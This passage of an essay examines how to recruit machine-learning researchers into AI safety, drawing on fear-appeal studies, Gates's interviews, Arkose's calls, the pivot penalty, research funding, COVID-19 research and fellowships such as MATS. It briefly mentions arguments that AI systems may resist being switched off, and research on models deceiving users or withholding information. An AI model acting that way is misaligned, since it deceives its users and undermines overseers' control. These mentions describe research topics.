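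Other findings give more support to emotional appeals. People are more likely to act on an intention if they feel morally obliged to or expect to regret doing nothing, and a blunt warning could produce both feelings. Intentions also last better when they are based on how people feel about doing something than on a calculation of its consequences. But this applies more to researchers who find safety problems fascinating than to those who are only afraid of what will happen if nobody solves them.

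People who intend to become a certain kind of person are less likely to follow through when others take notice of the intention, apparently because they feel they already are that person. A vision researcher who tells his friends he is "moving into safety" may be satisfied with their congratulations. But across 138 trials, getting people to monitor their progress improved behaviour by *d* = 0.40, and the effect was larger when they wrote the progress down or made it public. A recruiter would therefore do better to ask people in three months what they have done than to applaud their plans.

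The best-known remedy for the gap is the if-then plan, which links a specific occasion to a specific response. For example, someone who wants to work on safety might plan, "If my paper is accepted in May, then I will write to two safety groups that afternoon." The person thus decides in advance when to act and what to do. Sheeran and Webb cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies in which such plans had an average effect of *d* = 0.65 compared with an intention alone.

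That estimate has since shrunk. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, which found an average effect of 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. Studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and the estimate depends on how one corrects for this. One method left the overall figure almost unchanged at 0.35, while another cut it to 0.15. The old figure implied that making a plan more than triples the odds that a person acts, and the new figure for behaviour implies an increase of about 60%. That is still worth a few minutes of planning. The plans worked better for people who were already highly motivated, so people who plan still need a reason to act.

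### Tetanus booklets at Yale

In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) tested fear and planning together by trying to get Yale students to have a free tetanus injection at the university's health centre. Some students read a frightening booklet and others a milder one. According to Anecdote's *Tetanus icky not so sticky*, a popular retelling, the frightening booklet had dramatic descriptions and graphic pictures of catheters and tracheotomy scars, while the milder one described the disease dispassionately. Some students also received a specific plan for getting the injection, which included the injection times and a campus map with the health centre circled. Comparison groups received either the plan without a fear message or neither.

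Fear improved students' attitudes to the injection and strengthened their intentions to have it, but this didn't necessarily mean that they went. *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square* (Yarnold, 2016) reports how many did, apparently combining the students who read the frightening booklet with those who read the milder one.

| What students received | Had the injection | Did not | Share who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
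| Fear message and plan | 8 | 21 | 27.6% |
| Fear message only | 1 | 29 | 3.3% |
| Plan only | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 60 | 0% |

Leventhal and colleagues found that the more frightening booklet did not lead to more injections than the milder one. The plan led to more injections, but only among students who had read one of the booklets, so the researchers concluded that some arousal was necessary for action.

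Later accounts of this result contradict each other. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, an article for marketers, presented it as a success for high fear, which is true of the students' intentions but not of whether they got the injection. Anecdote, which took the story from Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point*, says that fear made no difference and that the map alone explained the result. It also describes two experiments, with the map added after the first one failed. That version leaves out the fact that none of the 30 students who got the plan without the fear message had the injection.

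Yarnold complains that Leventhal's later summary, that plans affect behaviour "while level of fear does not", misled the field. In Yarnold's analysis, fear and planning work together, and fear plays the larger part. The two accounts conflict less than Yarnold suggests, because Leventhal compared more fear with less, while Yarnold compared some fear with none. A message may need to convince people that the danger is real, but gruesome detail may add nothing. Since a dispassionate description was enough, the students may have needed to be aware of the danger more than to fear it.

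Only nine students had the injection. If two fewer had gone in the most successful group, the difference the plan made among those who read a booklet would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect is also suspiciously large. The plan multiplied the odds of having the injection by about 11, equivalent to a *d* of 1.3, which is nearly five times the average effect of if-then plans on behaviour in the 2024 meta-analysis. The direction of the result is believable because hundreds of later tests agree that plans help, but recruiters shouldn't expect a map to multiply recruitment by eight.

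On this evidence, Holtman was right to treat agreement and career change as separate problems, though Holtman might dislike part of each finding. A calm case may be enough to persuade most researchers that safety deserves more work, but fear helped persuade the tetanus students, which suggests that a frightening case could persuade researchers more strongly. Practical directions made the students much more likely to act, but extra fear did not. Directions had no effect on their own, much as Peters and colleagues found that efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high.

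The comparison also shows that expectations should be low. Even among students given both the message and the map, 21 of 29 did not go to a nearby clinic for a free injection, and a career change is far more demanding.

Stuteville argued that fear works when a single act removes the danger and the person cares little about what they are giving up. After two women died from eating spoiled tuna in the early 1960s, Americans almost stopped buying tuna, because they could easily eat something else. Smokers had no such substitute. Cigarette shipments fell by 2.4% in 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's report on smoking, and rose by 2.8% the next year. Stuteville reasoned that if only one cigarette brand had been suspect, its customers would have switched to another at once.

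A machine-learning researcher who learns that a particular dataset is harmful can switch to another, much as the tuna buyer can. A researcher who learns that the whole field is dangerous is closer to the smoker. Stuteville thought smokers coped by disputing the evidence or assuming they would be the exception. A researcher can similarly decide that their own area of AI is harmless, but unlike the smoker, they may be right. Stuteville admitted that the psychological part of the theory is hard to test. After the article appeared, smoking in America fell by more than two thirds. Fear may have prompted many attempts to quit, but taxes, smoking bans and treatments for addiction helped smokers succeed.

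### Gates's 97 interviews

Gates's interviews from February and early March 2022 bear more directly on Holtman's question, because Gates interviewed machine-learning researchers and later asked what they had done. Of the 97 people interviewed, Gates chose 92 from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021 and five on recommendation. The largest group was doctoral students, with 38 people. Each conversation covered when very capable AI might arrive and two arguments that it would be dangerous: that such systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 people accepted the first argument, and 55 accepted the second.

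In Gates's interviews, 55 people said whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 attached conditions. They needed to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined mostly said the problem was not theirs to solve, given their other priorities, skills and positions. Some would have needed to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and some thought they were too far from the forefront of the field to be useful. Many interviewees also believed that companies, governments or society were taking care of the problem.

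Hardly anyone gave a lack of fear as their reason for refusing. They asked for information about the work and how it matched their skills, which is roughly what the Yale students got from the map. But people don't always know or admit why they turn something down, and some may have said "it isn't my area" out of politeness when the interviewer's argument hadn't persuaded them.

The figure of 24% (13 of 55) overstates interest among researchers generally. Gates tended to skip the question with people who thought advanced AI would never come or who rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. If none of the people Gates skipped were interested, the figure for the whole group is 13%. The wording of the question also varied, and one person sorted most of the answers, but nobody checked all of them.

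Accepting the argument that AI will not do what its designers intended had little to do with wanting to work on the problem. Among the 50 people with an answer to both questions, 24% of those who accepted the argument were potentially interested in such work and another 8% already did it. Of those who did not accept it, 31% were potentially interested and none already did such work. This comparison is also biased, because the sceptics whom Gates asked were probably more open-minded than other sceptics. Still, it does not support the idea that recruiting people is mostly a matter of convincing them of the argument.

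Gates emailed 86 of the participants five to six months after their interviews. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 (15%) said it had led them to take any new action in their work. That is about two people acting for every seven whose beliefs changed, which is higher than Hobbhahn's guess of fewer than one in ten. But an hour's private conversation is a stronger treatment than a chat beside a poster, and a "new action" could be as small as reading a paper.

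Thirteen people had expressed interest in working on alignment. Eleven of them replied to the follow-up, and none reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either declined or given no answer when asked about working on alignment. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the people who act are mostly those who intended to. It may be luck. If each of the 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of them acted. But the result should worry a recruiter who counts expressions of interest.

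Agreeing with the arguments did not predict action much better. Nine of the 47 people who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions took some action, compared with three of the other 35. But five of the 46 who had accepted the argument about being switched off took action, compared with seven of the other 36. So few people acted that neither difference means much.

Gates had no comparison group, and researchers who regularly hear about AI might have changed their beliefs or read a safety paper that spring even without an interview. Participants also sent their replies to the person who had interviewed them, which gave them a small reason to overstate the interview's effect. Even so, the replies are among the few records of what machine-learning researchers reported doing months after hearing the case for safety research.

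### Arkose's 311 calls

Gates went on to found Arkose, a non-profit that tried to turn this kind of conversation into recruitment. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-on-one calls with 311 mid-career machine-learning professionals. The calls combined a warning with practical directions for acting on it, as the booklet and map did in the tetanus experiment. Staff introduced the catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the person's expertise, and pointed out particular jobs, grants and courses. Afterwards, they could introduce the person to one of 41 expert advisers, and 114 people set themselves goals that Arkose would check on.

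Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 researchers a week and had a response rate of 2.3%. The rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director. Arkose attributed the drop partly to having approached the most promising people first, and partly to the new director living in Britain, which meant Americans had to take calls in the morning. Those who took part were a small and unusually willing minority of the people Arkose approached.

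After the first call, 52% of participants filled in a feedback form, and 78% of them said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. Participants who didn't fill in the form may have benefited too, but people who found the call useless had less reason to respond.

Most of the acceleration was slight. Of the first 86 people to give Arkose feedback, 61.6% felt the call had brought their involvement forward by up to three months, and 13.9% by three to twelve months. Three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory, and that count was still three after 115 people had responded.

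People can accurately report that a call accelerated their involvement in AI safety without ever changing career. Suppose a call leads a statistician to read her first paper on AI safety in July instead of September. Her involvement has accelerated by two months, but she may still be working on crop yields ten years later. Asking people how much sooner they will enter the field treats them all as already on their way, so their answers can't distinguish the few who will get there from the many who will not. If someone was certain to become a safety researcher, two extra months of their work are worth having, and Arkose called one to three months "a great outcome" for somebody as senior as a professor. But the call would not have increased the number of researchers.

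The timing of the form is another problem, because people filled it in just after speaking to someone friendly who wanted to help them. They had not yet done anything, so they were predicting their own behaviour, and people carry out only about half of what they intend, even when it is much easier than changing career.

There is little evidence of what people did later. Arkose also sent a form six months after each call, and had received 12 replies by the time it had held 223 calls. Five of those people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are real actions by a high proportion of the 12, but people who had acted were presumably the most likely to reply, and applying for a job does not mean getting one. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes, it said that privacy made it hard to share individual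 successes and offered a graph of the six-month answers instead.

People followed through more often on smaller steps. Of 14 people who gave Arkose feedback on an introduction to an expert, nine had spoken to the expert within about six weeks, and all nine found the connection valuable. Contacting a named person who expects your email is about as close as recruitment gets to following a map to a clinic. Training programmes can track which jobs their alumni take, but Arkose spoke to 96% of its participants only once, for 37 minutes on average.

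Calls like these might be worthwhile even if they rarely lead to a career change. Arkose expected them to cost about $1,000 each. At that price, 223 calls would cost $223,000, or about $74,000 for each of the three people who reported a significant change of trajectory. That would be cheap for an experienced researcher who spent the next twenty years on safety and very expensive for one who went back to their old subject within months, but nobody has published what the three did next.

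Arkose closed in 2025 because it had run out of money, after applying to all the major funders of this kind of work. Several told Arkose it was close to meeting their standard but gave little explanation. Arkose guessed that they feared a clumsy approach might put senior researchers off AI safety. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the calls worked. While it was still raising money, Arkose had said it could fail for a more basic reason, which was that changing research direction in mid-career might be too much to ask of people who had only just heard about the risks.

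## What a change of field costs a researcher

A student choosing a first research topic gives up very little by choosing AI safety, but someone ten years into a career gives up papers they could have written, colleagues who know their work, and sometimes income or the right to stay in a country. A recruiter who asks both a doctoral student and her supervisor to work on AI safety is therefore asking much more of the supervisor.

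### From doctoral student to company engineer

An anonymous commenter under Ruthenis's essay described the position of doctoral students in 2022. They do most academic research and need early successes that others can recognise. A machine-learning student with no paper at a leading conference by the second or third year may face "a talk about their future". The commenter thought the sensible strategy was to start several projects that could each go from nothing to a finished paper in under a year, and count on at least one succeeding. The commenter did not think AI safety offered anything like this, and expected most students to refuse the risk.

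As a hypothetical example, suppose a student has time for three projects before her department reviews her progress. If each has an even chance of becoming a conference paper, she has an 88% chance of publishing at least one. If safety projects are less predictable and each has a one-in-five chance, the figure falls to 49%. She could care a great deal about safety and still decide to wait until she has her degree, but by then switching would mean giving up a specialism.

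Ruthenis said safety projects were so unpredictable because progress on alignment was hard to measure, the problem did not split neatly into parts people could work on separately, and the results did not improve anyone's product. Schulman, writing about methods for improving human supervision of AI, added that the subject lacked benchmarks and datasets, and that experiments needed human participants and a fair amount of computing power. Being frightened would not help a student get past these obstacles any faster.

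Postdoctoral researchers have less time, because their contracts often last only two or three years and they have to apply for the next job well before the end. Someone who spends the first year learning a new subject will apply with a record in their old field and almost nothing in the new one. Hiring committees usually look for a person in a recognised field, and they may decide that this applicant fits neither.

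*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than average during the first dozen years of their careers, and more often after that. This is consistent with early switching hurting productivity, but doesn't prove it, because young scientists also leave topics on which they are making no progress.

Tenure protects a professor's job but not the laboratory, which depends on grants for particular projects and on doctoral students who are halfway through theses on the old topic. Invitations to speak also come from people who admire the old work. Gautheron (2023) linked power and institutional stability among physicists to more stable research agendas, and found that social capital, roughly a scientist's connections, mattered more for moves between distant areas. A professor who knows nobody in AI safety would therefore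 find the move harder than one with a friend there.

Professors use the security of tenure to explore. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi et al., 2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics and found that they produced more novel work after getting tenure, but fewer highly cited papers. Restrictions on grants may hold researchers back more than habit does. Fast Grants, which gave scientists quick money for COVID-19 research, surveyed its recipients, and 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). The recipients had just applied for money to work on something new, so they were probably more willing to change direction than most scientists.

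An engineer at a technology company has no publication record to protect but may lose more money. Part of the pay usually comes as shares received over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. A foreign engineer may also need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave the country. That rules out the common suggestion that newcomers take six months off to read.

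### The pivot penalty

Scientists who change topic also tend to produce less successful work, at least at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The pivot penalty in research*, using 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They scored each paper by comparing the journals in its reference list with those the same researcher had cited before. A score of 0 means the mix of journals was the same, and 1 means there was no overlap. They then checked whether the paper was among the 5% most cited in its field and year.

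Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% reached the top 5%, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. A researcher who writes twenty papers could expect to have one or two papers in the top 5% at the first rate, but would probably have none at the second. Hill and colleagues found this pattern in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown stronger over five decades. The patents of inventors who moved to new areas showed a similar decline.

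People who change topic may differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can't by itself show that changing topic lowers the impact of a researcher's work. Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who had been relying on somebody else's paper when a journal retracted it. The retraction wasn't their fault, but it gave them a new reason to leave the area. They moved further from their earlier topics than similar researchers did, and the impact of their work fell.

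Citations are a good measure of what a safety recruit risks personally, because employers and funders pay attention to them. They don't reliably show the value of the recruit's work, since a paper that helps prevent a catastrophe is valuable even if few people cite it. The study also scored papers one at a time, so it provides little evidence about how someone is doing five years after a move.

The size of the penalty depends on how far the researcher moves from their earlier work. A language-model researcher who starts testing whether models deceive their users will still cite much of the same work, and so may hardly have moved by Hill and colleagues' measure. A computer vision specialist who takes up AI policy has moved almost as far as possible. Recruiters can therefore reduce the penalty for experienced researchers by offering each one the useful problem closest to their current work,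 even if it isn't the most important one.

### What it takes to pay scientists to move

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay asked, "Where's the money?" and argued that people who want more safety research should pay for it, including the 90% that will turn out to be bad. Ruthenis relayed Logan Riggs's suggestion to pay top researchers to work on alignment, on the theory that they would either solve it or discover how hard it is.

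The best evidence on how much money it takes to get researchers to change topic comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied calls for proposals on particular topics by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A typical call set aside two or three million dollars for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers used software to score how closely each scientist's earlier papers resembled the topic, then looked at who applied. From how scientists weighed funding against staying close to their earlier work, Myers could estimate how much extra funding would make them willing to move a given distance from it.

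A scientist needed the prospect of about four times as much funding to accept a change of one standard deviation. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a general audience, gave a figure of roughly $4 million for a 30% change in what a scientist works on, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

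An example in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* shows how small a change of one standard deviation is. A scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next use monkeys to test a vaccine against dengue, a related virus, or against the monkey equivalent of HIV. The second option is about one standard deviation further from her previous work than the first, and most outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

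Similarity to past work mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply for funding. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists whose work was in the top 1% for similarity to a call were much more likely to apply, an effect about 100 times larger than that of being at the 80th percentile. So a funder who announces a large new AI safety programme should expect applications mainly from people whose research was already close to safety.

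These dollar figures don't translate directly into a budget for AI safety. They are research funds, not personal income, and Myers inferred the $4 million from scientists' decisions about whether to apply, not from actual offers of that sum. Biomedical scientists also have equipment to replace, with single items often costing over $100,000, whereas a machine-learning researcher can take the same skills and software to a new problem. The NIH also tends to issue these calls for subjects that scientists have neglected, much as they had neglected AI safety in 2022, so some of the reluctance may have been about the subjects themselves.

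Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Those who won funding published more than those who lost, and more of their work was on the chosen topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. A field-builder who pays for a two-year project may therefore get two years of safety research from someone who then returns to their old field. Still, Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than offset the extra expense.

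Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to change direction. Grants pay for producing results, so scientists have to do much of their retraining before they can write a convincing application.

### The rush into COVID-19 research

In 2020 a great many scientists took up a new subject, COVID-19, within months. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, found 720,801 people who had published on it by August 2021, over 7% of everyone who had published anything since the start of 2020. The field gained 245,222 new authors in 2020 alone, while the highest yearly figure for HIV/AIDS was 17,968, in 2016.

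Researchers did respond to the threat of COVID-19, but publishing one paper on it is a much smaller change than switching careers. In a survey of 64 specialists in children's ear, nose and throat medicine, *Perspectives on the Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Research*, 41% had added COVID-19 research to their existing work, and none had stopped their other work. Many of the COVID-19 publications were also short. Only 54% were full research articles, while 22% were letters, notes and editorials.

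Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, most researchers stayed close to their own fields. Among authors with at least five papers, 37% of those in emergency and critical care medicine published on COVID-19, compared with 20.6% in public health and 1.7% in physics and astronomy. Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty here too. COVID-19 papers drew far more citations than other papers, but among them, those further from their authors' earlier work drew fewer.

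Influential scientists were about twice as likely to join in as established authors overall (18.7% against 9.3%), although they had the most to lose from neglecting their old subject. This is probably partly because they publish more, usually with large teams, and so had more chances to appear on at least one relevant paper. Adding a topic as a professor is much less risky than switching topics as a postdoc.

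Whether scientists published on the virus depended mainly on whether they had anything to contribute. Physicists were about one-twelfth as likely to publish on it as public health researchers, even though they could catch it too and it was killing people scientists knew. Fear could explain some of the difference, since doctors who saw patients die may have been more frightened than physicists. In the survey of ear, nose and throat specialists, 20% said that fear of spreading the disease had changed their research aims. They weren't asked how, and some may have dropped studies that required close contact with patients.

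Practical conditions were unusually favourable. The tasks were obvious, and scientists already knew how to do many of them, such as sequencing a virus, testing an existing drug or counting cases. Journals wanted the papers. *Exploring team dynamics during the development of a multi-institutional cross-disciplinary translational team* reports interviews with a group preparing a grant proposal on the disease. Members mentioned growing funding opportunities and called it a "fashionable cause". Early-career researchers could also gain from the move. Jamali, Nicholas and colleagues (2023), in *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers’ career prospects*, surveyed 800 of them and found that a quarter had shifted towards pandemic-related topics. Half of those benefited, mostly through higher productivity and impact.

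Money mattered less at the beginning than one might expect. Marginal Revolution quoted a complaint that the NIH had funded none of the many proposals from the University of California, Berkeley since the pandemic began. According to the think tank IFP, the NIH spent fastest on businesses that could produce tests, not on research scientists. Many scientists evidently started without waiting for a grant.

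Universities closed their laboratories during the pandemic, and according to *Using Scientific Articles on COVID-19 to Introduce the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, many researchers switched to COVID-19 because studying the virus was the only way to reopen their labs. Researchers who change topic usually give up the work they would otherwise have done, but these researchers could not have done that work anyway. Nothing comparable has happened in machine learning, where a vision researcher who ignores AI safety can carry on as before and probably publish another paper.

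AI safety in 2026 has some of the other conditions. It has a recent emergency in the attack on Hugging Face, it has money, and leading conferences accept its papers. It also has some clear tasks, such as testing whether a model will deceive its users. But nobody can say which experiments would make a superintelligence safe, whereas virologists could say what a vaccine trial had to show. The danger is also less visible than the pandemic was in 2020, when people could see hospitals filling up. Researchers still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

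A rush of newcomers can also do harm. A 2020 Route Fifty article criticized sloppy trials that wasted millions of dollars and "overconfident poseurs" who published misleading work on subjects they knew nothing about. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 28% of authors had published their COVID-19 research mainly outside the three specialisms they knew best, including an expert on solar cells who wrote about infections among healthcare workers. If fear had persuaded a tenth of all machine-learning researchers to join AI safety in 2022, the field would have had far too few experienced people to supervise them.

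### Calling present work safety research

Researchers can join a fashionable subject with much less sacrifice if they describe their current work as part of it instead of changing fields. For example, a researcher who measures how often language models give wrong answers might add an opening paragraph about the dangers of unreliable AI to her paper and send it to a safety workshop. She would lose no time, reputation or grants, because her research would stay the same.

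Critics use the term safetywashing for presenting ordinary AI progress as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on general tests into a single measure of ability, then checked how closely the results of various safety tests correlated with it. Many correlated very closely, including TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company can improve its score on such a test just by building a more capable model. A researcher who works on one may sincerely believe they have moved into safety while contributing to the same progress as before.

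Relabelling can also divert money. Myers's results suggest that a new fund will mostly attract researchers who have to change their work the least. A funder who counts grants or papers will think the field is growing, but the work that nobody was doing before may remain undone. Ioannidis and colleagues use the word "covidization" for a similar problem in medicine, where a sudden, intense focus on COVID-19 distorted research.

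The best argument on the other side is that a project should be judged against what the researcher would otherwise have done. Ruthenis thought that persuading an AI researcher to take up a project does good overall if the project makes some progress on alignment and advances capabilities no faster than their previous work did. By that standard, safety research can help capabilities to some extent, though the essay series *Pragmatic AI Safety* had recommended avoiding this altogether. But the argument only applies if the project changes, because there is no gain when someone merely rewrites the introduction to the same work.

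The new label can still lead to a new project. At the workshop, the researcher who counts wrong answers may meet somebody who asks whether the right answer was represented inside the model. Her next experiment could test that, and the one after could look for signs that a model is withholding information. Each step is small enough to avoid most of the pivot penalty, and she keeps publishing. For a postdoc who can't go a year without publishing, this may be the only realistic way into safety research.

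Whether relabelled work is empty therefore depends on what people do next, and nobody seems to have followed a group of relabellers to find out. Such a study would be fairly easy with Hill and colleagues' measure. Someone has changed only the name of their work if their papers still draw on the same sources three years after they began calling it safety research.

### How the costs had changed by 2026

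The anonymous commenter's description of AI safety is out of date. In 2024 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan and colleagues, won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a weaker judge find the truth, was one of the methods Schulman had called underrated two years earlier. In 2025 another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, gave one of its three outstanding paper awards to work on why language models' safety training is so easy to undo. A doctoral student can now run an experiment on an existing model, finish it within a year, and submit the results somewhere her supervisor respects.

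This has made safety research less risky for students, but it has also weakened one attraction Ruthenis listed, that the field was less crowded and still had easy discoveries to make. Students may also cluster around whatever is quickest to publish, and some of the problems that made the subject unpredictable in 2022 remain.

Pay has also risen, in capabilities research as well as in safety. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on severe risks from its models, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That was a senior post, and most safety jobs pay less, especially at non-profits. On the capabilities side, Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An engineer with an offer like that would give up more by moving to a non-profit than an engineer would have in 2022.

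An engineer probably gives up the least by moving to another team inside the same AI company. The engineer usually keeps the same salary, shares and visa sponsorship, and already knows the systems. People who think these companies should not be building such systems will object that the engineer still depends on the company whose work may need criticising.

AI has made it more rewarding to stay in an established field. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI in their papers published over three times as many as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers. The tools favoured well-tested fields over new ones. The differences in output and career progress may partly reflect who adopts AI, but a postdoc who spends a year retraining now has to compete with people who spent that year publishing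 at the faster rate. But the same tools can also shorten the retraining by explaining unfamiliar papers and writing much of the code for a first experiment.

Professors have seen the least change, because their grants and students are still tied to the old topic. But they can add a subject without dropping one, as some ear, nose and throat specialists did when they took up COVID-19 research. A computer vision professor can give one new doctoral student a safety project at very little risk and, if it goes well, move the rest of the laboratory into safety as the old grants run out.

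## What programmes and offers have moved people into safety work

People choose jobs for the pay, the colleagues and the interesting problems as well as for the good they might do. In a 2022 essay, Ruthenis thought AI safety could recruit on those grounds too, citing attractions such as available funding, a good culture, much research that needed little computing power, and some that suited people who preferred mathematics to ordinary machine learning. Recruiters who mention these things have an ulterior motive, to prevent a catastrophe, but Ruthenis saw nothing underhand in that as long as they admit it.

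Ruthenis did not expect this to work on leading researchers, who presumably already have good pay and interesting problems. But it might attract many newcomers, and it gives recruiters something to offer someone they have just asked to give up capabilities research. Ruthenis also suspected that small obstacles put off many people, and guessed that making entry 10% easier might double the number of entrants.

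One such obstacle is not knowing what help exists. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of one survey of would-be entrants recalled that between 20% and 70% of them had wanted help that was already available. The range is too wide to be a very useful measurement, but even 20% would be a lot of people to lose because they lacked a list of the available help.

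### What the programmes offer

The largest research fellowship is MATS, which pairs people with experienced safety researchers for 12 weeks. For the intake starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 of computing a month. This removes several of the costs of changing field, at least for those 12 weeks, and more than 80% of fellows who apply for a six- to twelve-month extension get one. In the summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage*.

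While raising money for 2026, MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and said that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety. MATS's latest figure is 75% of those who graduated before 2026. It may be lower only because the 2025 graduates have had less time to find jobs.

ARENA, a course of about five weeks in London, teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. It had 27 in-person participants in autumn 2025. In its eighth round, participants' average self-rated confidence that technical safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Six had a full-time safety job arranged by the end. After the seventh round, ARENA reported that four people were in recruitment processes and another 24 were applying for jobs or planning to. People who start at 7.4 have mostly made up their minds, so ARENA's main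 contribution is probably to make them employable.

BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale and at an earlier stage. It runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, and its *About us* page reports more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. It also says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term on the same page.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) instead reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, or about 14%, had full-time AI safety roles. That is almost as many people as the same article counts in the whole field in 2025. The field has grown since then, but the more likely explanation for the similar totals is that the two counts define a safety role differently.

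80,000 Hours advises people individually, runs a job board and suggests candidates to employers. Other organisations pay people to make the move. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, gives similar grants. One went to Alexandra Souly, a Microsoft engineer who decided to change career after a BlueDot course convinced her that the work was urgent. The money let her leave her job and take a master's degree.

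Nearly all these schemes wait for people to apply, but the organisers of Praxis, a weekend workshop in August 2026, chose whom to invite. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the guests as 40 of the best competitive debaters of the past two decades, including 20 national champions. As *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* explains, the organisers picked them from competition results, sent them some reading, gave them two days of talks and then helped interested guests with applications. It is too early to know how many will stay in the field. Champion debaters are also very different from Holtman's researchers and managers, so the method still needs to be tried on machine-learning professors.

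### How selection inflates the success rates

If 75 of the 100 people who finish a fellowship go on to work in safety, the fellowship might have caused all 75 of those careers or none of them. People who apply to an AI safety fellowship already want to work on AI safety, and the organisers choose the applicants most likely to succeed, so a large share could end up in the field even if the fellowship had no effect.

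Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. In the alumni survey from MATS, one of the more open programmes, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people that keen would probably have found another way into safety work.

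A counterfactual estimate has to establish whether the person would have entered the field anyway, and whether the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good. If either is true, the field is no larger than it would have been. Almost nobody has tried to establish the second, because it means asking employers. The exception Thomas-Walters found was 80,000 Hours, which identified 15 headhunting cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

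For the first question, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. The two groups should be nearly alike, so if many more of the first group are working in safety eighteen months later, the programme probably caused the difference. This assumes that small differences in application scores mean little, which MATS's data support. Across three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows (MATS, 2026).

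The 63 people on MATS's waiting list in summer 2026 are a natural comparison group. But a simple comparison between them and the 126 people in the other group would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Most other programmes are smaller, which is why Thomas-Walters wants them to pool their data.

These programmes could look like a much worse investment if many fellows would have gone into safety anyway. At $40,800 each, 100 fellows cost about $4.1 million. If all 75 who later work in safety owe their careers to the fellowship, it cost about $54,000 for each of them. If 60 of them would have gone into safety without it, the fellowship added only 15 people, at about $272,000 each, or five times as much.

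In reply, Kidd said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety work sooner, and deliberately chooses the strongest applicants. Kidd argued that experienced mentors, who volunteer their time, are much rarer than good fellows, so admitting people by lottery would waste mentors' time when there may be only a few years left. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail, though privately. These are reasonable objections to the randomised trial that another commenter had suggested, but they have little force against Thomas-Walters's design, which uses past applicants and would not change who gets a place.

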